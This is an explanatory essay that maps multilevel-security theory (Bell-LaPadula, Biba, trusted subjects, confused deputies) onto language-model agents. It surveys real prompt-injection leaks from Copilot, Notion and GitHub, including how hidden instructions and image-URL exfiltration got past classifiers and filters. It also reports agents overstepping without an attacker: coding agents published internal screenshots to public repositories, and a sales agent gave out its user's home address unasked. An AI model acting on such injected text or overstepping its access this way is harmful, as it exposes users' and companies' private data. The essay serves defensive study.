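# Language-model agents as trusted subjects across security levels, and the lessons of cross-domain guards

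## Security levels, flow rules and agents that read from many sources

Multilevel security deals with computers that hold information of different sensitivity and serve people who are allowed to see different amounts of it. Its main aim is to stop information from moving from more secret places to less secret ones. The United States Air Force and its contractors worked out much of the theory in the 1970s, when users had begun to share computers and commanders wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same machine. Working systems never followed this aim completely, because people sometimes had to release an unclassified summary of a secret file. Builders therefore exempted certain programs, called trusted subjects, from the rules and put inspecting devices, called guards, between networks.

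Language-model agents raise the same difficulty again. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a request by the model that surrounding software carries out, such as reading a file or sending a message. Within a minute, one agent may read a private mailbox, a company's internal files and a stranger's web page, and then send an email. These sources belong to different security domains, each of which is a set of data, users and machines under one policy and one authority. The rules of the 1970s would forbid any program from combining these steps, whether or not it used a language model.

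### Labels and dominance

Governments classify documents by the harm that disclosure would do. Landwehr's *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (1981) describes the American military levels, which are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. A person receives a clearance for a level only after an investigation. Because few people need to know everything at their level, officials also assign some information to categories by subject, such as nuclear weapons. A reader then needs both clearance for a document's level and permission for each of its categories.

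A label records both things: a level and a set of categories. Label A dominates label B when A's level is at least as high as B's and A has all of B's categories. In symbols, with *l* for the level and *C* for the set of categories,

(*l*₁, *C*₁) ≥ (*l*₂, *C*₂) if and only if *l*₁ ≥ *l*₂ and *C*₁ ⊇ *C*₂.

*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) uses the example of a personnel database with the categories "salary" and "medical". The label (Top Secret, {salary}) dominates (Secret, {salary}). It does not dominate (Secret, {medical}), despite its higher level, because it lacks the medical category. The reverse is also false, so these two labels are incomparable. If someone combines a file from each, the result needs a label that dominates both, and the lowest such label is (Top Secret, {salary, medical}). Adding another source can raise the label of the result but never lower it.

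Each added category doubles the number of possible labels. Four levels and eight categories allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, though Sandhu cites a scheme based on common military practice that used only 21.

### The Bell-LaPadula rules

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a series of reports that turned this paper practice into a mathematical model of a computer. They worked at MITRE, a research corporation under contract to the Air Force. Their model has subjects, which are running programs acting for users, and objects, which are containers of information such as files. Writing λ for the label of either, the two rules are:

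- **Reading:** subject *s* may read object *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*).
- **Writing:** subject *s* may write object *o* only if λ(*o*) ≥ λ(*s*).

The literature calls the read rule the simple security property and the write rule the \*-property, pronounced "star property". Both are "only if" conditions, so a program that meets them may still fail an ordinary permission check, for instance because the file's owner has not granted it access.

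The read rule applies to programs what clearances already required of people. The write rule is stricter for programs than for people, because it stops a program running at Secret from writing an unclassified memo, which a person with a Secret clearance may do. Landwehr explains the difference by comparing programs with pencils. A pencil cannot leak a document without its user's help, but a program's author may have written it to copy whatever it displays, without the user's knowledge, to a place where the author can read it.

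Sandhu illustrates the danger with three users. Tom has a file called PRIVATE and gives Dick, but not Harry, permission to read it. Dick is honest, but he uses a text editor that Harry supplied. The editor also copies PRIVATE into a new file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Every step passes the permission checks, because the editor runs with Dick's access, and Dick may both read PRIVATE and share files that he creates. A program like this, which appears useful but contains hidden hostile functions, is called a Trojan horse. Sandhu thinks it hardly practical to require that all software on the machine be free of Trojan horses.

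Labels close this route without anyone having to find the hostile code. Suppose Tom and Dick have Secret clearances, Harry has none, and PRIVATE carries a Secret label. If Dick runs the editor at Secret, every file it writes must be Secret or higher, and Harry cannot read the copy. If Dick runs it as an unclassified program, the editor cannot read PRIVATE at all. More generally, whenever a subject *s* under both rules reads *o*₁ and writes *o*₂,

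λ(*o*₂) ≥ λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*₁),

so information can move only to a label that dominates the one it came from. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, points out that an early version of the write rule compared the two files directly. Bell and LaPadula brought in the program's own current label later, partly because it made the checks simpler to build. Rushby also restates their central result, which is a plain induction: if a system starts in a state that satisfies both rules, and no command can lead from such a state to one that breaks them, then every state the system can reach satisfies them.

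The model restricts a harmless editor as much as Harry's. Nobody knows what an arbitrary program does inside, so the model treats every possible flow as a real one. A person with a Secret clearance who wants to write an unclassified memo has to log in again at the lower level, where they can't read the secret files. The rules also don't protect against Harry if he has a Secret clearance himself, because they only control movement between labels.

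### Integrity as the mirror image

Secrecy rules do not protect programs and data from damage. The Bell-LaPadula rules let an unclassified program write to a Secret file, which could corrupt it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which set out what others soon called the Biba model, examined how to keep programs and data behaving as their creators intended. It compared attacks on a program to attacks on a person. Overwriting the program or its data directly is like using a knife, while getting the program itself to take in bad data or run a bad subroutine is like poisoning the person's food.

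Biba's answer gives every subject and object an integrity label as well, here written ω, and turns both rules around:

- **Reading:** subject *s* may read object *o* only if ω(*o*) ≥ ω(*s*).
- **Writing:** subject *s* may write object *o* only if ω(*s*) ≥ ω(*o*).

The write rule prevents a less reliable program from directly damaging a more reliable one. The read rule prevents indirect damage through input, so a program that people rely on must not read anything less reliable than itself, even if it looks harmless.

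That is a heavy restriction, and the same report described two looser policies. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity label falls to that of the least reliable thing it has read. MITRE found this behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program could lose the right to modify files it needed, and only a restart would restore that right. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its label, but it must check what it reads. This policy is the most convenient but gives the weakest assurance, because it depends entirely on how well the program checks its input.

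A system can enforce both secrecy and integrity if it keeps two independent labels on everything. Sandhu shows that if one label serves both purposes, the two sets of rules conflict, and a program can read and write only objects whose label equals its own.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Rules of this kind need a mechanism to enforce them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described one five months before the first Bell-LaPadula report. Anderson's panel was advising the Air Force on how to share a machine among users with different clearances when one of them might be hostile. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a subject to reach an object against a record of what that subject may do. The panel required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyze and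 test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, running on a Honeywell computer. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory, but it suspended the check whenever the operating system was working for the user, so some accesses went unexamined. GCOS itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

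The check must always run. If builders suspend it for some group of programs, Anderson argued, those programs become part of the security machinery, and they too have to be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. This machinery was later called the trusted computing base. The *Glossary* to the Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the security policy. In other words, it is every part whose failure could break the policy, including any program exempt from the check, whether or not anyone has examined that program.

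### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself, but an agent adds software that can. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools this software offers into retrieval tools, which fetch information by searching or reading, and execution tools, which change something by writing a file, sending a message or running a command.

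The loop starts when the software assembles the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. At first, the context holds the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call. If it produces a call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an agent updates a file by calling a file-reading tool, generating the new content and then calling a file-writing tool. The model chooses each step based on what is in the context at that point, including the results of all earlier calls, rather than following a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance.

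Agents of this sort are in wide use. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that Perplexity's general-purpose agents reach millions of users and thousands of enterprises, though they do not count how many had linked a mailbox or a work account. They also describe the rapid spread of ready-made connectors to outside services, and an open-source assistant, OpenClaw, that connects a model to a person's local files and to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Discord.

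### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Kim and colleagues call it indirect when the attacker has no contact with the agent and leaves the text in a web page or document that the agent may later retrieve. In the direct form, the attacker controls part of what the user types or pastes in. In a typical case from Li and colleagues, a web page contains a hidden instruction to read the user's Google Calendar and send the entries to the attacker's server. A browsing agent loads the page for an innocent purpose, the instruction enters the context with the rest of the page, and the agent's next tool call opens the calendar.

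Related attacks have affected ordinary software for decades, because computers store programs and data in the same memory. Engineers responded by separating the two at a higher layer. For example, a well-written web application passes a visitor's input to its database as a value, which the database never parses as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and runs the same computation over all of it. Developers mark which passages come from the user and which from a tool, and training makes models more likely to respect the marks. But the marks are also part of the input, and a model can still fail to respect them. Li and colleagues write that at this layer "there is no binary distinction between code and data".

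The text on the web page works much like Harry's editor, which did its harm with Dick's access; the text does its harm with the access of whoever set the agent to work. Restricting the agent to its user's permissions does not help, since the editor never exceeded Dick's. The attacker's job is now easier, though, because Harry had to get a program onto Dick's machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) warned of a similar piece of preparation, in which someone built a "trap door" into an application beforehand and a particular string of input characters would set it off. Nobody has to build a trap door into an agent, because the model is meant to act on text.

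In Biba's terms, a web page that an agent reads is a low-integrity object. Most agents in effect run under Biba's ring policy, which lets them read anything and leaves their permissions unchanged afterwards. The model therefore has to judge which passages to disregard, and prompt injection succeeds when it judges wrongly.

Suppose an agent bound by the strict rules reads a Secret file and an anonymous web page in the same context. To read the file it needs a secrecy label of at least Secret, and to read the page it needs an integrity label no higher than the page's. It may then write only to objects that are labelled at least Secret and whose integrity labels are no higher than the page's. For example, it could write a scratch note that people with Secret clearances know to distrust. Emailing an outside address would break the secrecy rule, and changing the company's accounts would break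 the integrity rule. If the agent can still do either, it is exempt from a flow rule, and security depends on its behaving correctly.

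## Programs exempt from the flow rules, and how far an agent is exempt

People working at different levels on a computer that follows the Bell-LaPadula rules share a printer. The print server, the program that runs the printer, has to store all their files, put the right marking on every page and send everything to one device. At Secret it could produce only Secret pages, but as an unclassified program it could not read the Secret files. *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (Williams, 1992), a handbook from the American centre that evaluated secure computers, lists the print server among the programs likely to need an exemption from the rules, along with the terminal server, which receives what users type at every level.

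Both programs break the rules without defeating their purpose, because a Secret file is still printed on pages marked Secret. The task is harder for a word processor that an intelligence analyst uses to cut a Top Secret document down to Secret, because some of the text it reads at Top Secret must end up in a Secret file. No label separates the sentences she may keep from those she must remove, so the program must write out exactly the text she left in, with no deleted text remaining anywhere in the file.

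Bell and LaPadula allowed for such programs in the model itself. *Reasoning About Security Models*, by McLean, gives Bell and LaPadula's definition, in which the write rule applies only to a chosen set of subjects and every other subject is a trusted subject. Bell, in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, traces the idea to trouble with an early MITRE prototype of a secure Unix, for which the original write rule was too simple.

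Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, reviewed the secure systems that developers had built, begun or planned over the previous 10 to 15 years and concluded that "virtually all applications require functions that violate the Bell and LaPadula model". Even if a developer proved that a design obeyed the rules, the working system would violate them somewhere. The builders of SIGMA, a military message system, put the forbidden operations into a "trusted job".

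### View-max, alter-min and span

In its first form the exemption was all or nothing, because a subject either obeyed the write rule or did not. Later designs gave each subject two labels. Its view-max is the highest label it may read, and its alter-min is the lowest label it may write. In the version of the model that Bell uses, these take over from the subject's single label:

- **Reading:** subject *s* may read object *o* only if view-max(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*).
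- **Writing:** subject *s* may write object *o* only if λ(*o*) ≥ alter-min(*s*).

If the two labels are equal, these are the original rules, and whatever the subject writes dominates whatever it has read. If view-max is higher, this is no longer guaranteed. For example, a subject with a view-max of Secret and an alter-min of Confidential may copy a Secret file into a Confidential one, but it still cannot read Top Secret files or write unclassified ones.

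Williams calls a process partially trusted to the extent that its alter-min does not dominate its view-max. This gap is the process's span. Because the definition also covers categories, a process can have a span even when everything it reads and writes is at one level. Suppose a law firm's program reads client A's files and writes to client B's. Its view-max includes A's category, but its alter-min can't, because B's files lack that category.

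For integrity, the dangerous flow is in the opposite direction, from unreliable sources into reliable records. The view label therefore sets the least reliable data a subject may read, and the alter label sets the most reliable data it may write. The subject is trusted to the extent that its alter label is higher than its view label. GEMSOS, an operating system of the 1980s, gave every process both labels, each with a secrecy part and an integrity part. It classed a process as single-level if its two labels were equal and as multilevel if they differed. A single-level process can still read many sources, since it may read anything below its own secrecy level that is reliable enough.

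The Army Secure Operating System (ASOS) let a process break the write rule only if it held an exemption called the "security-star-exemption". The people who generated the system had to grant this in advance, and the parent process had to grant it too. Most ASOS programs could therefore never break the rule, and the few that could ran with the exemption only when they needed it.

GEMSOS limited how far down a program could carry information, while ASOS limited which programs could do so and when. An agent that keeps every tool throughout a task has neither limit. Williams uses the extent of a program's exemptions to gauge how much harm it could do by abusing them, and so how much evidence its builders need that it behaves correctly. By that reasoning, builders should work out an agent's span before deciding how much testing it needs.

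### System Z and free relabelling

Span is meaningful only if programs cannot change labels at will. McLean, of the Naval Research Laboratory, made this point in 1987 with an invented system called System Z. Its only kind of action is to answer any access request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest level, recording a permission and granting the access. All labels are then equal, so each dominates every other and both flow rules hold. System Z is therefore secure by the induction that Bell and LaPadula relied on, even though any subject can read any object.

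McLean concluded that a definition of security must restrict the steps between states as well as the states. Under his conditions, one action may add an access or change a label, but not both. This rule excludes System Z, but it would still allow a system to lower the label of a file that nobody has open and then grant access to it in a second action, so a designer must also decide who may change labels.

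Some readers had objected that the model's tranquility principle already forbade relabelling. McLean answered that Bell and LaPadula's own worked example, for the Multics operating system, contained a rule that changed labels. He added that a model without relabelling would be too restrictive to be practical.

Bell replied the following year, agreeing that System Z met the definition but denying that this exposed a flaw. The model covered three chosen properties, and a designer who disliked free relabelling could add another, such as strong tranquility, under which labels never change once the system has started, or weak tranquility, under which they change only when an authorized subject explicitly asks. Bell also described a legitimate use for System Z's action. Forward observers carry a computer on their backs, and if the enemy is about to capture them, it overwrites every file and then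 regrades everything to Unclassified. This looks the same in the model as regrading files that still hold their secrets, because the model tracks labels and accesses but not what the files contain.

McLean and Bell disagreed mainly about what a security model is for. On either view, showing that a program obeys the flow rules proves little if the program may also choose the labels. An assistant that summarises a confidential file and marks the summary as public passes every label check, even if the summary still contains the confidential figures.

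### A payroll assistant

Suppose a company has three secrecy levels: Public, Internal and Restricted. A payroll officer cleared for all three uses an assistant with three tools. The first reads payroll records (Restricted), the second reads and posts messages in the company chat (Internal), and the third fetches web pages (Public).

Fetching a page is a write as well as a read. The software sends the page's address to a server, whose owner can record whatever the address contains. If the model builds an address that ends in an employee's salary, the salary has left the company before the page arrives. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) makes the same point about loading an image, calling an outside service, or giving the user a link to click. The assistant's view-max is therefore Restricted and its alter-min is Public, the widest span the company's labels allow.

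Integrity needs a separate scale, based on who could have written the material. From least to most reliable, the levels are Anyone, who can write a web page; Staff, who can post in the chat; and Payroll office, which alone can change payroll records. The assistant reads web pages and writes to the chat, which colleagues trust, so it spans Anyone to Staff.

The table gives both spans as tools are removed, assuming that the assistant's replies appear on a Restricted screen and that the officer treats them as unverified drafts. Under these assumptions, the replies widen neither span.

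| Tools left | Secrecy: highest read → lowest written | Integrity: least reliable read → most reliable written |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll, chat, web | Restricted → Public (two levels) | Anyone → Staff (one level) |
| Payroll, web | Restricted → Public (two levels) | Anyone → Anyone (none) |
| Chat, web | Internal → Public (one level) | Anyone → Staff (one level) |
| Payroll, chat | Restricted → Internal (one level) | Staff → Staff (none) |
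| Payroll, chat (reading only) | Restricted → Restricted (none) | Staff → Anyone (none) |

Removing the assistant's chat tool does not improve secrecy, because the assistant can still carry payroll data to the web. Removing the web tool instead helps more, but the assistant could still post a salary where the whole company can read it. If it also loses the ability to post, it becomes single-level, since it can read both payroll and chat but reply only to the officer. The assistant would also be single-level if it had only one of the original tools.

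Text the officer types also counts as something the assistant reads. An assistant with only the web tool again spans two levels as soon as the officer pastes a salary into the request. If the officer copies its replies into the pay run without checking them, the replies are no longer drafts, and the assistant's integrity span extends to the payroll records.

If the full assistant could change payroll records as well as read them, for instance to update an employee's bank account, its secrecy span would stay the same, since Restricted is the top level. But its integrity span would grow to two levels, from Anyone to Payroll office. Text on a web page could then cause the assistant to redirect an employee's wages without revealing any payroll figures to an outsider.

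### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Agent developers rarely work out labels like these and more often use a checklist. The best known is by Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". His "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending them the data, as researchers had already shown on products from Microsoft, GitHub, Google and others. Willison advises users to avoid the combination.

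An agent with access to both private data and external communication has a secrecy span that reaches outside the organisation. If it also reads untrusted content, a stranger can use that content to steer it into sending private data out. Willison's test is looser than the Bell-LaPadula rules because it requires all three conditions. The Bell-LaPadula rules forbid the span whatever the program reads, since the program itself may be a Trojan horse.

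Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It lists three things an agent may be able to do: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these abilities within one session, meaning a run that starts with a fresh context. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the words "change state" because the trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker could, for example, use an agent to redirect wages without stealing any data.

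The payroll assistant has all three properties, so it fails both tests. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant that searches the web and knows its user's private details may visit only addresses that trusted sources returned, and none that it built itself. The same limit would stop the payroll assistant from writing a salary into an address, though its choice among the permitted pages would still carry a little information.

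Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. The agent might start with open web access and no private data, then permanently lose its means of communication before it opens internal systems. Its view-max and alter-min both start at Public and move to Restricted together. It therefore never has a secrecy span, even though it uses both the web and the payroll file during the session. Because the web pages are still in its context, it must not change payroll records after the switch.

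Both checklists give a yes or a no where span gives a distance, and they miss several cases:

- **Mistakes.** An agent that reads only trusted material may hold private data and send email, and it satisfies both tests with its secrecy span intact. Google researchers, whom Willison quotes in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025), give the example of a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update". The agent may pick the wrong Mike. Meta states that its rule does not cover agents' mistakes.
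- **Leaks inside one organisation.** The assistant with payroll and chat cannot communicate externally. If the developer regards colleagues' messages as trustworthy, it passes both tests, yet it can still post salaries to the whole company. The law firm's program could likewise mix two clients' files without sending anything outside.
- **Damage without private data.** An agent that reads web pages and edits a company's public help pages may hold no secrets, but strangers can influence what customers read there. In a passage he later added to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as "safe". One of the rule's authors accepted this and revised the diagram, describing the rule as a minimum. Meta's phrase "sensitive systems" would catch some of these cases, depending on what the developer counts as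 sensitive.
- **Memory.** Google's researchers also warn that an agent may store a malicious passage as a "fact" and act on it in a later, unrelated session. A fresh context does not help if the agent loads its old notes into it. The notes need the integrity label of the web page they came from.

A developer can apply either checklist in a minute, which is faster than drawing up labels for every tool. The checklists work best as a first filter. Failing either one means that an agent has a wide span and is exposed to strangers, but an agent that passes may still have a span that matters to the people whose data it holds.

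### Fixed code and the confused deputy

The payroll assistant occupies the same position as an older trusted subject such as a print server, but builders trusted the print server because it ran fixed code that reviewers could examine before anyone relied on it. If a Secret file contained the sentence "mark this page Unclassified", the server printed the sentence and marked the page Secret. An agent that reads the same sentence may obey it. The software around the model is fixed, and the model may be too, but reviewers cannot predict from examining them how the agent will respond to a page written later.

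In October 2025, 14 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The attackers could adjust each attempt after seeing the result of the last one. Willison reports that their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, the majority of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Human attackers in an online competition with 500 participants defeated all 12. Approving an agent for a wide span therefore means trusting it whatever it later reads, including text by people who want to misuse it.

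Fixed code had problems of this kind too. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write to SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

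Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep the two apart. Its code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave it the extra permission. Tymshare first added a way for a program to state which authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to change the billing records would have had no capability for them to give.

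Like the compiler, an agent that follows a web page's instruction to send out payroll data is a deputy with access that the page's author lacks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorised to take, and that they must verify on whose behalf it acts. But the compiler could tell which file name came from the user, and lacked only a way to specify whose authority it meant to use. An agent can have an adequate way to specify this and still mistake a stranger's sentence for its user's request.

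This difference has led to disagreement about how far the old remedy applies to language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but can only make confusion less likely and less damaging in a language model. He recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of any party whose information it processes, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. This is close to Biba's low-water-mark policy, with permissions in place of integrity labels, and it has the same drawback, since the payroll assistant would lose access to payroll after reading one web page.

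Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, proves that a rule of this type excludes confused deputies, whatever happens inside the deputy. Write *C*(*e*) for the authority available at an event *e*. If several earlier events *p* directly caused *e*, the rule requires

*C*(*e*) ⊆ ⋂ *C*(*p*),

so an action may use only the authority that all its causes share. Suppose the officer's request carries authority to read payroll, post in chat and fetch pages, while a web page's author could only fetch pages. Once both have influenced the assistant, it may only fetch. The page can still mislead the model, but it cannot gain the officer's authority by doing so. Gallo's result and David C's warning are therefore compatible, since Gallo limits what a confused model can do and David C doubts that anyone can stop it from being confused.

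Gallo also draws on Rajani, Garg and Rezk, who found a gap in Hardy's remedy. Capabilities stop an attacker from naming a file the attacker has no right to use, but they do not always stop the attacker from influencing what a deputy writes with a capability it legitimately holds. An assistant with a capability for one chat channel cannot post anywhere else, but text on a web page may still lead it to post salaries in that channel.

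The theorem holds only if the system records every relevant cause and checks every protected action. A language model computes each output from its whole context, so the cautious choice is to count everything in the context as a cause. The assistant could then almost never combine payroll data with the web. Gallo allows a system to combine authority in a separate, explicitly authorised step. For the payroll assistant, a person or a small program would have to decide whether a particular figure may go into a particular message, and would then hold the exemption.

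## Recorded leaks from agents that held data from several domains

By 2025 several widely used products could, like the payroll assistant, read private files, read text written by strangers, and send data out. Security researchers have shown that an attacker could steal data through them, though this does not prove that anyone has. In other cases agents exposed real data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

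### Attacks that researchers demonstrated

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the company's email and documents and adding what it finds to the model's context. Email from strangers arrives in the same mailbox. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a team of security researchers, told Microsoft that a single email from outside could make Copilot give away whatever else was in its context, without the recipient clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published the attack as EchoLeak on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

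The data left in a web address, as a salary could leave the payroll assistant. Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that in this family of attacks, the injected text leads the model to write a link whose address contains private data. If the address belongs to an image, nobody needs to click, because browsers load images automatically.

Microsoft had safeguards at both ends of this route. *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack evaded a classifier that looked for injected instructions and then got around the filter that removed links from Copilot's answers. The classifier had to recognise every attack, and the filter every way of writing a link. If both failed, nothing else separated a stranger's email from the company's files.

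Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, meaning that it worked on a product in use, though no customer is known to have lost data.

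Notion, a workspace app in which companies keep notes, documents and databases, introduced agents with version 3.0 in September 2025. A day after the release, Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* described a demonstration by Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity. Raghuram hid instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background. When the agent processed the file, it read a confidential list of clients, put their names and revenue into a web address, and opened that address with its search tool. The agent had permission for each step, and The Decoder reports that CodeIntegrity considers traditional access controls insufficient here.

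The demonstration used staged data, so no customer lost anything. Notion acknowledged the abuse of web search as a risk. According to a copy of its help page hosted by RevGenius, Notion improved its detection of hidden commands in uploaded files and gave administrators controls to turn off web search or restrict which addresses an agent may use. Detection does not change the agent's span, and it works only if it recognises the attack. Turning off web search reduces the span, but Notion makes customers responsible for these settings.

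In January 2026 another security company, PromptArmor, found a second way to leak data from Notion. hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026) summarises its report. Hidden instructions in a job applicant's CV made the agent add an image to a hiring tracker, with the tracker's text in the image's address. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside address, but by then it had saved the edit and the browser had requested the image, so the data left even if the user refused. The check ran too late to work as a reference monitor. Notion had not fixed the flaw when PromptArmor published.

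Data can leak more simply through GitHub, where developers store and review code, because an agent can publish what it has read. GitHub keeps code in repositories, which may be private or public. Anyone can usually open an "issue", a message that reports a bug or asks for a change, in a public repository. In May 2025 the company Invariant Labs tested an agent connected through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models tools. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained an attacker's instructions, which led the agent to copy data from the user's private repositories into a public pull request, a proposed change to the code.

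The researchers did not regard this as a bug in GitHub's server, which had carried out requests that the user's credentials allowed. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that they thought users could prevent the leak by checking each action, but that many probably choose "always allow". That August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as passwords and access keys. It warned that the scan would not stop leaks of other data. For example, the scan would not detect an unreleased product plan, because the plan contains no passwords or keys.

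GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant could leak data by a different route. The researcher Omer Mayraz hid instructions in an invisible comment on a pull request. When a developer with access to private code asked Copilot about that pull request, the assistant encoded the code in a series of image addresses. The image requests went through GitHub's own server, so they looked like normal traffic. Dataconomy gives the severity of the flaw, known as CamoLeak, as 9.6. According to VPN Central's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*, GitHub responded by turning off images in Copilot Chat. That blocks this route, but a hidden comment can still influence an assistant that can read private code.

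In July 2026, data could again leak from private to public repositories, this time through Agentic Workflows, a product GitHub had launched that year. It let an agent read issues and act on them without a person present. Noma Labs posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change of wording got past them. Noma thought no code fix was possible and proposed a warning in the documentation, but GitHub had not added one.

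Others put more of the blame on the customer. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured, and Forkast lists the limits GitHub recommends, including an access token that works for only one repository. These accounts are compatible. Nobody knows how to patch the model so that it never follows instructions in an issue, but a token for the public repository alone would have prevented the agent from reading the private file. With that token, however, the agent could not do work that needs both repositories.

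### Leaks without an attacker

In the largest recorded case, many coding agents put screenshots in public repositories so that they could link to them from pull requests. Developers often ask a coding agent to change a screen and show reviewers how it looks before and after. GitHub let people attach images to a pull request in a web browser, but coding agents work from the command line, where they could send only text.

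*PixelLeak*, published by the security research team Glow Labs on 29 September 2026, counts more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, including a frontier AI laboratory and one of the world's largest technology companies. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account for the screenshots, which showed a utility company's billing records. At a financial services firm, the images showed a withdrawal screen for a named client.

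Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model. Glow asked the agent to change the colour of a header in a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent worked out that reviewers would not see images stored in the private repository and that it had been told to add nothing else there, so it created a public repository. Its written reasoning covered whether the images would display, but not who else could see them.

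No security check detected the transfer. In 93% of cases the images were in repositories under an employee's own username, outside the part of GitHub that the company monitored. Scanners would have had trouble with the images anyway, because they process text, not pixels. About a third of the organisations had developers running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots, and in several large ones the agent had found it by itself. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable "skill" within a week. They then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features still months from release.

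The data belonged to real companies, and anyone could download it. Glow does not establish how many people did. It began to notify the organisations on 9 September, and the manufacturer's images were still online when Glow made contact. Eight days earlier, GitHub (2026) had added a command that attaches images to issues and pull requests, and had mentioned coding agents among the command's users. The command removes the reason for the workaround, except on GitHub Enterprise Server, which the first release does not support. An agent that holds a developer's credentials can still create a public repository. Glow also advises companies to stop agents from working unattended. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) quotes its advice that the security team, not each developer, should control the setting that allows this.

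A coding agent that read only its own company's code would have passed the lethal trifecta test, but the Bell-LaPadula rules would have stopped it.

Consumers' agents have also shared too much. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, reports that Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without telling him. The buyer arrived late at night, and Muse replied from Robb's account that he was there. Robb had put Muse in charge of the sale, and a buyer who collects an item needs an address, so a rule that kept the address private would have prevented the pickup. The process lacked a step in which Robb decided whether this buyer should have it. Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong,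 but Sataua reports no change to the product.

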